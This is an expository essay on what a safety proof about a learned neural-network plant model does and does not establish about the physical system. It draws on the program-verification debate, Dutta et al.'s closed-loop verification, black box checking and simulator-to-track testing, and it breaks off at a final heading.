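# What a proof about a learned plant model establishes about the physical system

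## Physical system, learned model and proof: the basic terms

Control engineers design devices that keep a physical system behaving as its operator wants. A thermostat, an autopilot and an insulin pump all repeatedly measure what the system is doing and adjust its inputs. Engineers now often use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure fits to data. One network can choose the inputs, while another, fitted to records of past behaviour, predicts how the system will respond. Researchers have written programs that can sometimes prove that the controlling network, joined to the predicting network, will never enter a dangerous state. This result is about the two networks, and it applies to the aircraft or the patient only as far as the predicting network matches their behaviour, which the proof does not establish.

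Engineers call the physical system under control the *plant*, whether it is a factory, an aircraft, a robot arm or a diabetic patient's glucose metabolism. The plant's *state* is the set of numbers that, together with the inputs, determines what it does next. For a car in a lane, these might be its position, heading and speed. The *controller* is the rule that turns the current state into an action. Plant and controller together form a *closed loop*, in which the action changes the state and the next action depends on the new state. Errors can build up because each step starts from the state the previous step produced. We treat time as a series of steps and write x for the current state, u for the action and x⁺ for the state one step later.

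A *specification* is the formal statement of what counts as safe. It usually names the states the loop may start in, the states it must avoid and how long it must avoid them. The *reachable set* contains every state the closed loop can enter from the permitted starting states, so the loop is safe exactly when this set does not overlap the forbidden region. Computing the reachable set exactly is rarely practical when a neural network is in the loop, so verification programs usually compute a larger set that is guaranteed to contain it. If the larger set does not overlap the forbidden region, the loop is proved safe. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the overlap may contain only states the loop can never enter.

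A verifier is *sound* if it never outputs "proved" when the property fails for the object it analysed. That object is a file that describes the controller and how the plant responds. Soundness therefore guarantees that a "proved" result is correct for the file, but not for the physical system.

### The plant, the equations and the network

People who work on control often use "the system" to mean the physical system, the equations that describe it, or a model trained on its data. For a patient with an insulin pump, the physical system, or plant, is the patient's body. A physiologist can describe it with equations that include terms for how fast insulin enters the blood and how fast glucose leaves it. An engineer can also train a neural network to predict the next glucose reading from recent readings and doses. When such a network takes the plant's place in an analysis, it is called a *learned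 model*, or surrogate. Researchers in robotics and AI more often use the term *world model* for a model of how an environment responds to actions. Learned world models often predict camera images or compressed encodings of them.

Omissions are easier to spot in the equations than in the network. A person wrote the equations, so a reader can see that they leave out exercise. The network consists of thousands or millions of fitted numbers, and reading them wouldn't reveal the same omission. It may predict well where the training data were dense and badly where they were thin. Its *domain of validity* is the region of states and actions on which someone has established its accuracy, and a reader can't tell from the network alone where that region ends.

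Some networks learn from measurements of the plant. Many others learn from a simulator, a program that solves the engineer's equations, because simulated data are easy to produce and put no patient at risk. The network then approximates the equations, which themselves approximate the body, and the two errors can add up. Testing the network on fresh simulator output shows how well it matches the equations, but not how well the equations fit the patient.

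### A proof that holds for the model and fails for the plant

A small example is enough to show the trouble. Let the state be a single number x, say the amount by which a temperature differs from its target. The specification is that a loop starting anywhere with |x| ≤ 1 must never exceed 1.5 in either direction. The controller pushes back in proportion to the deviation:

u = −0.15x

Suppose training has produced the learned model x⁺ = 1.1x + u, which a network with one linear unit can represent exactly. Substituting the controller u = −0.15x gives x⁺ = 1.1x − 0.15x = 0.95x, so the deviation shrinks by five percent at every step. If |x| ≤ 1 now, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.95, and repeating the argument shows that |x| ≤ 1 at every later step. This is within the specification's bound of 1.5, so a sound verifier may correctly output "proved".

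Now let the plant obey x⁺ = 1.2x + u. With the same controller this becomes x⁺ = 1.05x, and the deviation grows by five percent a step. Starting both from x = 1 gives these values:

| Step | Learned model | Plant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1.22 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 1.48 |
| 9 | 0.63 | 1.55 |

The plant breaks the specification at step 9. No step of the proof was mistaken.

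The model's one-step error is 0.1|x|, which is 0.1 at x = 1 and 0.01 at x = 0.1. A working controller keeps the plant near zero, so data from ordinary operation would come mostly from the region where the error is smallest. An engineer who averaged the error over those data would think the model very accurate.

The size of the model's error does not by itself determine whether the plant is safe. With this controller, a plant of the form x⁺ = ax + u becomes x⁺ = (a − 0.15)x, so for positive a the deviation grows when a exceeds 1.15. The model has a = 1.1 and the plant has a = 1.2, so the deviation shrinks in the model but grows in the plant. If the plant had a = 1.0 instead, the model's error at x = 1 would still be 0.1, but the plant would be safe, with the deviation shrinking by 15 percent a step.

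If the two coefficients are swapped, an engineer who trusted the model would make the opposite mistake and discard a controller that works. With the learned model x⁺ = 1.2x + u and the plant x⁺ = 1.1x + u, the model's state rises above 1.5 at step 9, while the plant's state has fallen to 0.63.

### Four ways a result can compare with the plant

An analysis of a learned model can produce a proof of safety or a *counterexample*, which is a starting state together with a run from it in which the loop breaks the specification. The plant may be safe or unsafe in either case.

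| | Plant safe | Plant unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the model is safe | The conclusion is true of the plant as well | False assurance |
| Counterexample in the model | Spurious counterexample | The analysis may have found a real failure |

*False assurance* is a correct proof that the learned model is safe when the plant is unsafe. It requires an *optimistic model*, one that predicts a safe outcome where the plant's outcome is unsafe. Optimism applies to individual predictions, so the same network can be optimistic in some states and pessimistic in others. A *spurious counterexample* is a failure found in the learned model that would not occur in the plant. This definition concerns a single run, so unsafe plants can have spurious counterexamples too. For example, the model may fail from a cold start that the plant handles safely, while the plant may fail from a hot start that nobody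 checked. This is why the last cell of the table uses "may".

The verifier is sound in all four cells, so improving it does not move a result from one column to the other. No one can tell from the proof alone which cell of the top row applies. In the example, the proof is the same whether the plant's coefficient is 1.0 or 1.2.

### What running the plant can settle

An engineer can test a counterexample by running the plant, because a counterexample is a claim about a single run. It specifies a starting state and a sequence of events, so the engineer can put the plant in that state, switch on the controller and watch whether those events occur. With the coefficients swapped, nine steps from x = 1 would show that the predicted failure does not happen. Real plants are noisy, so the engineer may need several runs, and some predicted failures, such as an airliner collision, are too dangerous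 to test this way.

A proof of safety makes a claim about every permitted starting state, often for unlimited time, so no finite number of successful runs can establish it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that testing a program can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* explains that testers can try only some of the inputs, for only some of the time, and connects Dijkstra's remark with Karl Popper's account of science, in which observations can falsify a hypothesis. Short tests can also miss failures in the scalar example. A test of eight steps from x = 1 ends with the plant inside its limit. From x = 0.5 the plant passes 1.5 only at step 23, and from x = 0.1 only at step 56.

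A single run beyond 1.5 shows that the theorem does not carry over to the plant. An attentive tester could discover this sooner, because the theorem was stronger than the specification. It guaranteed |x| ≤ 1 for ever, and the plant is at 1.05 after one step. Comparing the plant with the model's predictions is therefore a much more sensitive test than waiting for the plant to go beyond 1.5.

In practice, engineers are probably more likely to discover a spurious counterexample than a false assurance. A spurious counterexample identifies a particular state to test on the physical system, and an engineer has a reason to test it before redesigning the controller. With a false assurance, there is no particular state to test, and the engineer has less reason to check a welcome result.

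### The argument over program verification

Computer scientists and philosophers argued about this gap in the 1980s, when the proofs concerned ordinary programs. Brian Cantwell Smith discussed a false alarm in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. Smith asked whether a proof that the warning program was correct would have prevented the alarm, and saw no reason to think so. The program had done what its designers' picture of the world required, but that picture left out the moon.

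Smith drew the program, the model and the world as three boxes in a row. A program that administers a drug, for instance, needs a model of the patient, in which the absorption rate may be proportional to body weight. The program and its specification both use the model's terms, and a proof of correctness shows that they agree with each other. Smith wanted to call this "relative consistency" and drop the word "correctness". Smith also wrote that "we have no theory" of the relation between the model and the world. Simulation does not help, on this account, because a simulator computes the model, and simulating x⁺ = 0.95x a million times would never reveal the plant's failure.

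Smith also worried that a specification might not capture what its users need, a problem that even a perfect model of the plant would not fix. For example, if the specification asks for two numbers A and B whose product is C, a program that always returns 1 and C provably meets it but is useless for factoring.

*Program Verification: The Very Idea*, by the philosopher James Fetzer (1988), makes the more sweeping claim that a completely reliable guarantee of a running program's performance "is not even a theoretical possibility". Fetzer reasoned that one can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, whereas a program running on a machine is part of a causal process. He was concerned with the step from the program's text to the electronics that execute it, while Smith was concerned with the step from the designers' model to the world outside the computer. Applying a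 proof about a learned plant model to the physical system involves both steps, but an error in the plant model is a problem with the step Smith described.

In *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven other computer scientists (1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They complained that he had attacked a straw man, since nobody in the field promised absolute guarantees about hardware. In a reply printed with their letter, Fetzer cited C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of the field, who had called programming an exact science in which all the consequences of running a program can be found from its text by pure deduction. Fetzer's reading of the field has some support in *The Very Idea of Program Verification* by John McCarthy (1989). McCarthy rejected Fetzer's conclusions but described the goal of verification as "to eliminate testing the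 program on cases".

The logician Jon Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reviewed the more careful replies. Bevier, Smith and Young (a different Smith) held that the difference between a physical logic gate and the corresponding mathematical function is too small to matter, and that anyone who denies the connection must also give up physics. Dobson and Randell granted that the hypothesis that a program will run correctly can be falsified but never proved, and they counted a proof as evidence that certain kinds of error are absent. Barwise thought that both camps were prone to what he called the Fallacy of Identification, mistaking a mathematical model for the thing it models. The theorems are about the model and apply to the machine to the extent that the model fits it, as in any other branch of applied mathematics. For a computer the fit is usually good,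 because people designed it and know how it works.

Barwise was much less comfortable about everything around the computer. The environment and the users are far harder to model than the machine, and many of the bugs in programs in general use come from situations the designers had not foreseen. McCarthy separated the two problems with the example of a program that clears aircraft to land. Whether the program issues the right instructions for the inputs it receives is a mathematical question about its text, but a safe landing also depends on the sensors, the radio, whether the pilots obey, and the absence of aircraft that are not using the system. McCarthy held that whether the aircraft land safely can also become a mathematical question, but only within a mathematical theory of how pilots and aircraft behave. A learned plant model is a theory of that sort, except that a training procedure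 produced it.

The dispute eased once people had said exactly what they were claiming. In *Some Issues Lying Beneath a Recent Exchange of Views*, a list of short theses, Fetzer (1990) argued that proofs supply only "relative, inconclusive evidence" about performance and should be one method among several. Charles Martin, a defender of formal methods who had been arguing with Fetzer online, replied that there was effectively nothing in the list to disagree with. Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who had signed the angry letter, later wrote in the same magazine that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models". The blogger egdaylight rightly connects this statement with Smith's paper.

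Verified programs have since proved more reliable than Fetzer's argument might suggest. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, judges that the argument works only against someone who would give up testing altogether. His example is seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers have verified all its functions, but they still test the code that the proof assumes to be correct, the timing, and whether the interface is the one they meant to specify. Researchers who looked for bugs in CompCert, a largely verified compiler, found them in the parts without proofs. This is good evidence that what is proved about a program usually holds for the machine running it, but it is not evidence of how well a neural network predicts a patient's glucose.

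Peter Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, objected to Smith's claim that all abstraction distorts. Someone who counts five oranges in a bowl leaves out many details but gets nothing wrong. A scale aircraft in a wind tunnel, however, is a separate object that resembles the original only in some respects. Ladkin conceded that Smith's doubts may be justified for models of this kind, including a simulation of how a body absorbs a drug. A learned model is also of this kind.

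Ladkin also proposed writing the specification as a conditional, which keeps the logic rigorous when part of the system is unpredictable. The proof then shows that the system is safe if the human operator behaves as specified. Whether the operator will do so still matters, but it doesn't affect the proof's validity. A conditional also fixes the scalar example. If the plant obeys x⁺ = ax + u for some fixed a between −0.85 and 1.15, then with the controller u = −0.15x every state that starts with |x| ≤ 1 stays there, because a − 0.15 lies between −1 and 1. For the plant with a = 1.2, this theorem is still correct but implies nothing about the plant's behavior, because its condition is false. Checking the condition requires measuring the plant. A network has no single coefficient to measure, so the usual substitute is an *error bound*, a number δ such that the model's prediction differs from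 the plant's next state by at most δ everywhere in a stated region.

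## A proof about two networks joined in a loop

An early proof about two neural networks joined in a loop did without any such error bound. Dutta, Jha and colleagues, in *Learning and Verification of Feedback Control Systems using Feedforward Neural Networks* (2018), started from a network F that predicts a plant's next state from its current state and the action. They trained a second network H to choose the actions, which gives the closed loop

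x⁺ = F(x, H(x))

They then proved that this loop, started anywhere in a set X₀, enters a target region T and stays there. They call this property *region stability*. It specifies where the loop must end up rather than which states it must avoid, but the proof uses reachable sets, as a safety proof does.

### Training the controller through the plant network

Training changes the weights of H but not those of F. It begins with a state x₀ drawn from X₀. H turns x₀ into an action, F turns the state and the action into a predicted next state x₁, H computes an action for x₁, and so on for k steps. Writing out all the steps, which engineers call *unrolling* the loop, gives one deep network in which F and H alternate and every copy of H has the same weights.

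The program then computes a loss for the run by adding up the squared sizes of the actions and a penalty for each state outside T, which grows with the distance from T. Because every part of the chain is differentiable, or nearly so, backpropagation, the standard training method, can calculate how a small change in each weight of H would alter the loss. The program changes the weights to lower the loss and repeats this with fresh batches of about 50 starting states.

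H learns which actions work on F, and the plant itself is not involved. If F overestimates the effect of an action, H will learn to act too weakly.

### Bounding what a network can output

A proof requires bounds that hold for every input in a region, because a low cost on sampled runs proves nothing about unsampled starting states. Finding these bounds is called *range analysis*. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) describes Sherlock, a tool the group had already built for this.

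Sherlock handles networks made of ReLU units, which pass on their input if it is positive and output zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units are on and which are off, the network is a linear function, and its maximum over a region with flat sides is easy to find. But the number of on/off patterns can double with every unit added.

Sherlock therefore alternates between a fast local search and a slower global one. Suppose the tolerance ε is 0.1. The local search climbs from a random input towards larger outputs and gets stuck at 2.0. Sherlock then uses an optimisation solver to check whether any permitted input gives 2.1 or more. The solver represents each unit's on/off state by a variable that must be 0 or 1, so its search covers the whole region. Suppose it finds an input that gives 2.4. The local search resumes from there and gets stuck at 2.7, and this time the solver establishes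 that no input reaches 2.8. Sherlock reports 2.8, which is a guaranteed upper bound and is at most 0.1 above the true maximum. Running the same procedure downwards gives a lower bound.

If F and H are both ReLU networks, the closed loop F(x, H(x)) is also a ReLU network. Sherlock can therefore bound the loop's next state much as it bounds the output of a single network.

### Carrying the reachable set forward

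The exact set of states after one step is a collection of flat-sided pieces, and the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of units. Dutta and colleagues replace the collection with a single *template polyhedron*. They choose a list of linear expressions in advance, such as position, speed, and position plus speed. For each expression, Sherlock finds a lower and an upper bound over all possible next states. These bounds define a region that contains every possible next state, and this region becomes the input set for the following step.

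Dutta and colleagues state as a lemma that after i steps each bound lies within iε of the best possible one. This is too optimistic for the step-by-step method. If the loop is x⁺ = 2x, the second step doubles an excess of ε from the first and can add another ε, giving 3ε rather than the lemma's 2ε. The template's shape can also make the bounds looser. If a loop turns a square by 45 degrees at every step and the template allows only upright rectangles, the enclosing square doubles in width every two steps, while the true set stays the same size. The method is still sound, because these errors only make the computed sets too large.

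The paper's second method largely avoids the problem by unrolling k steps into one deep network and bounding the state after k steps directly. Each bound is then within ε of the best possible, but the optimisation problem is much harder.

### Proving that the loop stays in the target

No computer can follow the loop forever, so the verifier needs a finite argument that covers every later step. Dutta and colleagues use *(k,l)-induction*. The verifier computes a set Xₖ that contains every state the loop can occupy after k steps, and checks that Xₖ lies inside T. It then computes where the states in Xₖ can be l steps later, and checks that they all lie in Xₖ. If both checks succeed, the loop's state is in Xₖ at steps k, k + l, k + 2l and so on. The verifier starts with k = l = 1 and raises them until the checks succeed or it stops without a proof.

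When l is greater than 1, a complete proof must also show that the loop stays inside T at the steps in between. The published pseudocode does not include this check.

In the scalar example, the learned model with its controller is x⁺ = 0.95x. The loop starts with |x| ≤ 1, and T is the region |x| ≤ 0.5. After 13 steps |x| can still be as large as 0.513, but after 14 steps it is at most 0.488, which is inside T. After 15 steps it is at most 0.463, which is inside the set for step 14, so the proof is complete with k = 14 and l = 1.

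Dutta and colleagues applied the method to seven nonlinear control problems from the literature, with two to four state variables each. They ran it on a server with 24 processor cores.

| Benchmark | State variables | Time to compute reachable sets | Steps unrolled for the target proof | Time for the target proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.5 s | 2 | 2.8 s |
| 2 | 2 | 2 min 25 s | 2 | 1 min 3 s |
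| 3 | 3 | 2 min 33 s | 5 | 3 min 10 s |
| 4 | 3 | 48 s | 3 | 18 s |
| 5 | 3 | 63 min 6 s | 16 | 111 min 45 s |
| 6 | 3 | 16 min 25 s | 4 | 9 min 19 s |
| 7 | 4 | 19 min 42 s | 8 | 22 min 1 s |

The number of unrolled steps seems to affect proof time more than the number of state variables does. Benchmarks 4 and 5 have three variables each and networks of similar size, but the target proof took 18 seconds with 3 steps unrolled and nearly two hours with 16.

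### What the theorem quantifies over

Rounding errors in the solver aside, a successful run establishes the following: for every x(0) in X₀ and every step t ≥ k, the state x(t) is in T, where x(t+1) = F(x(t), H(x(t))). The theorem quantifies over starting states and over time steps. The two networks and the two regions are fixed, and there is no variable that stands for the plant, for a disturbance or for an error in measuring the state. In words, the proof licenses this sentence:

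> From any starting state in X₀, the states that the plant network F predicts under the controller network H lie in T from step k onwards.

The proof covers the states that the plant network F predicts. Extending it to the states of the plant requires a premise about how closely F matches the plant, and the paper does not include one. The tolerance ε limits only the gap between the computed bounds and the network's true range, so reducing it does not bring F closer to the plant. In the scalar example, the bounds are exact and ε is zero. At step 14, the proof bounds every state of the model within 0.488 of zero, but the plant that started at x = 1 has reached 1.98.

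The paper's introduction describes plant networks fitted to actual measurements, but for the benchmarks the group trained F on simulations of known differential equations, with no physical plant. A claim about a real machine would therefore depend on the equations as well as on F. The group could have checked F against the equations fairly easily, since it had both.

One limitation Dutta and colleagues list is that their method "lacks a refinement loop" to turn a failed verification into new test cases for training. Dutta, Chen and colleagues (2019) added one in *Demo Abstract*. When the computed reachable set touched a forbidden region, they searched for an actual run that broke the specification, because an oversized set can touch the region even when no actual run does. They added the confirmed failures to the controller's training data and retrained the controller. Retraining did not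 change the plant model, but they had also replaced the plant network with the differential equations themselves, so their proofs no longer depended on how well a network had learned those equations. The largest of their 11 benchmarks was a quadrotor with 17 variables.

A summary can easily omit the premise about F. *Sherlock*, a later survey of the tool by Dutta, Kushner and colleagues, correctly defines the loop as two networks. But its results section describes the 2018 work as "verifying properties of various closed-loop cyberphysical systems" with neural networks as controllers, and that sentence doesn't mention that the plants were networks too.

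### Later proofs over learned dynamics

Researchers have since proved other kinds of properties, for larger systems and much faster. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, proved lower bounds on the probability of staying safe. Their loop is x⁺ = f(x) + v, where the network f represents plant and controller together and v is random noise with a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution around zero. They look for a *barrier function* B, a kind of danger score with four properties:

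- B is never negative.
- B is at most η in every starting state.
- B is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, B rises by at most β per step on average.

The average score after N steps is then at most about η + βN. Because the score is never negative, a low average means it can seldom reach 1. Specifically, the theorem guarantees that the loop stays safe for N steps with probability at least 1 − (η + βN). This method doesn't require computing the reachable set step by step.

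For the smallest network model of a pendulum, the method gave a lower bound of 0.995 on the probability. For the deepest model, the best lower bound was 0.492. The printed values of β fit the formula only if N = 1, so these bounds appear to be for a single step. When Mazouz and colleagues added another controller designed to lower β, the bound for the deepest model rose to 0.951.

The noise term covers only random scatter around the network's prediction, not consistent model error. A model that predicts 1.1x where the plant does 1.2x is wrong in the same direction every time, which noise with an average of zero does not describe. The training data again came from simulators. For a wheeled robot called Husky, the group trained a dynamics network and a controller network on simulated data, generated new data from these two networks, and used it to train the network f, to which the theorem's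 probability applies.

In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) trained controllers that they could prove safe for 80 steps of lane following, 50 steps of avoiding obstacles with a car or a two-dimensional drone, and 15 steps with a three-dimensional drone. They state the premise as an explicit assumption that a known ReLU network gives the system's next state, and defend it as very general because such networks can represent many systems "exactly or approximately". The proof applies to a system that the network represents exactly, but if the representation is only approximate, the proof also needs an error bound, which the assumption does not provide.

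Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning*, made computing reachable sets fast enough to use while a robot is moving. Their program accepts a plant model given as equations or as a neural network. It computed reachable sets for a simulated swarm of six drones, with 72 state variables, in about a fifth of a second. In a demonstration, it recalculated a real robot arm's plan about ten times a second as the arm pushed a T-shaped block. They state the limit: "Guarantees are with respect to the learned dynamics". They add that engineers could enlarge the reachable sets by a measured bound on the model's error.

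Shen and Chou's planner allows for some uncertainty by starting each calculation from a small box of states around the estimated one, and they list modelling error among the reasons for the box. But a box at the start does not represent an error that recurs at every step. In the scalar example, a box of any width around the starting state shrinks in the model and grows in the plant.

The same qualification appears in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks* (2026), which builds the safety property into the learned model instead of checking it afterwards. Its guarantees cover regions of the "learned model state space" and extend beyond it only when someone has explicitly characterised the mismatch between the model and the plant. Since 2018, authors have become more explicit about what such proofs cover, but these later theorems still need a separate premise to apply to the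 plant.

In *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, Hu, Liu and Wang (2026) prove stability for the unknown system itself under two assumptions. The system's equation must be a weighted sum of known functions with unknown weights, and the data must be varied enough to determine those weights. Exact measurements then give the weights exactly. For example, if the scalar plant is known to have the form x⁺ = ax + u, one exact measurement from x = 1 with u = 0 shows that a is 1.2. For imperfect data, Hu and colleagues derive conditions that must hold for every model consistent with the measurements. This version of the theorem therefore covers a set of possible plants. Neither version applies if the system's equation contains a term missing from the engineer's list of functions.

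## Failures that exist only in the model

When a verifier cannot prove a learned model safe, it may report a possible failure that would never occur in the plant. This can happen because the model is wrong or because the verifier's computed reachable set is too large. If the failure appears only because the set is too large, it cannot occur in the model either.

Suppose the loop that turns a square by 45 degrees at every step starts with x and y between −1 and 1, and x must never reach 1.5. No point gets farther than √2, about 1.41, from the centre, so the model is safe. But a verifier that can only use upright rectangles computes an upper bound on x of 1.41 at step 1 and 2 at step 2, so it reports an overlap with the forbidden region.

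An engineer can find the cause by replaying the suspected failure, in the model first and then on the plant.

| Replay in the model | Replay on the plant | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Not needed yet | The computed set is too large | Make the verifier more precise |
| Unsafe | Safe | The model is wrong along this run | Add the new measurements and retrain the model |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | The failure is real | Change the controller |

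In the turning example, the verifier becomes exact if the engineer adds limits on x + y and x − y to its template. New data would not help, because the model did not cause the error.

In 2000 Edmund Clarke and colleagues published *counterexample-guided abstraction refinement*, a method that automates this kind of repair. It replaces a large system with a simplified version that merges many states into one. A *model checker*, a program that searches all of a system's behaviours, then looks for a failure in the simplified version. If the original system cannot reproduce the failure, the method splits some of the merged states and searches again. The simplified version allows everything the original can do, so a proof about it also holds for the original, and only the counterexamples need checking. A learned model can leave out things the plant does, so proofs about it need checking too.

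### Black box checking

*Black Box Checking* (Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis, 1999) shows how to check both the counterexamples and the proofs when the system has finitely many states. One of its motivating cases is a customer who must test a product, such as a telephone switch, without seeing its design. The tester knows the possible inputs, can see whether the system accepts each one, and can always reset it. The same input in the same state always has the same effect. The tester also knows an upper bound n on the number of states.

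The procedure builds an *automaton*, a model with a finite number of states and a rule for moving between them, and improves it in a loop:

1. The tester runs experiments on the system, and a learning algorithm devised by Dana Angluin builds an automaton that fits the responses.
2. A model checker looks for forbidden behaviour in the automaton.
3. If it finds some, the tester resets the real system and tries the same inputs. If the system accepts them all, the error is real and the search ends. If the system refuses one, the counterexample is spurious, and the learning algorithm uses it to build a larger automaton. The procedure returns to step 2.
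4. If the model checker finds nothing, the tester runs a *conformance test*, a set of input sequences chosen to expose any difference between the automaton and the system. Any difference goes to the learning algorithm, and the procedure returns to step 2. If there is none, the system has the required property.

A counterexample is harder to replay when the failure goes on forever, such as a switch that never connects a waiting call. The model checker describes such a failure as an opening sequence followed by a cycle of inputs, and the tester cannot repeat the cycle forever. But if the system has at most n states and accepts the cycle n + 1 times, it must have returned to an earlier state at the same point in the cycle, so it can repeat the cycle indefinitely. A tester who does not know n and has repeated the cycle r times knows only that there is an error or that the system has more than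 r states.

### Why a conformance test needs a bound

For the conformance test, Peled and colleagues use an algorithm that Vasilevskii and Chow published separately in the 1970s. If the automaton has l states, the system has at most n, and there are p possible inputs, the test takes on the order of

l² · n · p^(n − l + 1)

steps. Suppose the learned automaton has 20 states and there are 10 inputs. Leaving out the constant factor, the formula gives these costs:

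| Upper bound n on the system's states | Inputs to apply | Time at a million inputs per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80,000 | 0.08 seconds |
| 22 | 8.8 million | 9 seconds |
| 25 | 10 billion | 2.8 hours |
| 30 | 1.2 million billion | 38 years |

The amount of testing needed depends mainly on n − l, the number of states that the automaton may have missed. These states could form a combination lock with the error in the last state, where one input leads from each state to the next and every other input leads back to the start. A lock with ten possible digits and five states has a four-digit code, so there are 10,000 codes to try.

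If the tester stops with one code untried, the responses so far fit equally well a system with no error and a system whose lock opens with that code. Peled and colleagues use this argument to prove that every testing strategy takes exponentially many steps in the worst case.

If the tester has no upper bound on the number of states, a longer lock remains possible after any finite amount of testing. Running the model checker again would not help, because its result for the automaton was already correct. The tester can conclude that the system is safe only by assuming that it has at most n states. Experiments cannot establish this assumption, so it has to come from knowledge of how the system was built.

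Testing without a bound is still useful. Peled and colleagues show that a tester who runs out of time can conclude that either the system is correct or both the system and its shortest failure exceed a certain size, which grows with the time spent. Combination locks are also unusual. For almost all randomly generated automata, the number of steps needed to find an existing error grows only polynomially with the number of states, although the number needed to prove that there is no error still grows exponentially. However, engineers do not design systems at random, and some build in passwords and codes.

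An aircraft or a patient has a continuous state, so it has no finite number of states n, and an error bound has to take the place of n.

### Searching a cheap model for an expensive model's failures

Engineers often want to find failures quickly and do not need a guarantee that none remain. A simulator at LuxSpace, a satellite company, takes about 84 minutes to compute 24 hours of a satellite's behaviour, and a search for failures can take hundreds or thousands of runs. *Approximation-Refinement Testing of Compute-Intensive Cyber-Physical Models* (Menghi, Nejati and colleagues, 2019) describes ARIsTEO, a program that searches a faster surrogate instead.

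ARIsTEO runs the simulator once, fits a surrogate to the recorded inputs and outputs, and searches the surrogate for a failure. It then tries the same inputs on the simulator. If the simulator stays safe, ARIsTEO adds the run to its data, refits the surrogate and searches again. If it reaches its limit on rounds without confirming a failure, it returns nothing and does not conclude that the simulator is safe. In the main experiments, the surrogate was a linear equation with fitted coefficients, simpler than a neural network.

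Menghi and colleagues compared ARIsTEO with S-Taliro, an established program that searches the full simulator directly, on five smaller public models. Averaged over the models and search budgets, ARIsTEO found a violation in about 48 percent of runs and S-Taliro in about 24 percent. The paper's figure of "23.9% more" violations is a difference in percentage points, so the rate roughly doubled. The gain varied widely between models. On an automatic transmission model, ARIsTEO found violations in 95 percent of runs and S-Taliro in 8 percent, but on two smart-home models ARIsTEO did no better than S-Taliro.

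The group estimates a 31.3 percent gain in speed, with average times of about 19 and 25 hours. It scaled these times up from the satellite simulator, because running the whole comparison there would have taken about 50 years. The group did use the simulator to test three versions of a requirement that the satellite keep pointing close to its target, each with two ranges of inputs. ARIsTEO found a violation in all six cases, in about four hours each, and the first candidate failure was always reproduced in the simulator. S-Taliro found no violations of the two stricter versions in the same time. Nobody tested the failures on a physical satellite.

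In *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025) used neural networks as surrogates and searched them with network verifiers and with adversarial attacks (programs that look for inputs that make a network go wrong). They also used a simulator to check whether each failure was genuine. The fastest verifier led to genuine failures in 11 of 37 benchmark problems, though the method did not support the specifications in 13 of the other 26. For seven of the 11, the verifier's first counterexample was genuine in every successful run. On one oscillator problem, however, it produced up to nine spurious counterexamples before a genuine one, and only six runs in ten succeeded.

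After a spurious counterexample, Kundu and colleagues' program excludes that exact input from the search but does not retrain the network. Nearby inputs remain in the search, and the network's error on them is nearly the same, which probably explains some of the repeated false alarms. ARIsTEO refits its surrogate, which can improve it.

Both groups chose their surrogates for how well they led to genuine failures rather than how accurately they predicted. This makes sense for a search, because the simulator exposes the surrogate's false alarms. But it gives no reason to think that a proof of the surrogate's safety holds for the system it models. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), which steers a learned formula towards a violation, also requires every counterexample to be checked on the system under test.

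### Simulated failures on a test track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether failures found in a driving simulator also occurred with a real self-driving car on a test track in California. The simulator was engineered, not learned. Its makers built a digital copy of the track from laser scans and photographs and combined it with models of how vehicles and pedestrians move.

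In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates, and walks on. The group varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before stopping, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The group chose seven cases and ran them on the track 23 times, with a dummy on a moving platform as the pedestrian.

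| Result in the simulator | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs the simulator predicted would be unsafe, 62.5 percent were unsafe, and of those it predicted would be safe, 93.3 percent were safe. Neither figure would be a reliable estimate for other scenarios, because there were so few runs and the cases were hand-picked. The one unsafe run among the cases predicted to be safe was a near miss at 1.94 metres, where the simulator had predicted 5.85 metres.

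One simulated failure reappeared in two of its four runs and the other in three of four, so the three safe runs do not mean that either failure was spurious. In one of these cases, the car hit the dummy on the first run, but on the fourth the car's centre stayed more than six metres from it. An engineer who had tried that case only once and seen a safe result might have dismissed a failure that could injure someone.

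A safe run can also mean that the crew did not recreate the right conditions. The platform could not start automatically at the chosen moment, so someone started it by hand when a countdown ended. Fremont and colleagues also list errors in the car's satellite positioning, differences between real and simulated sensor data, and different computer hardware among the possible causes of the gap between simulated and real results. Repeating a test also takes a lot of labor. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

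### Failures found in a learned video model

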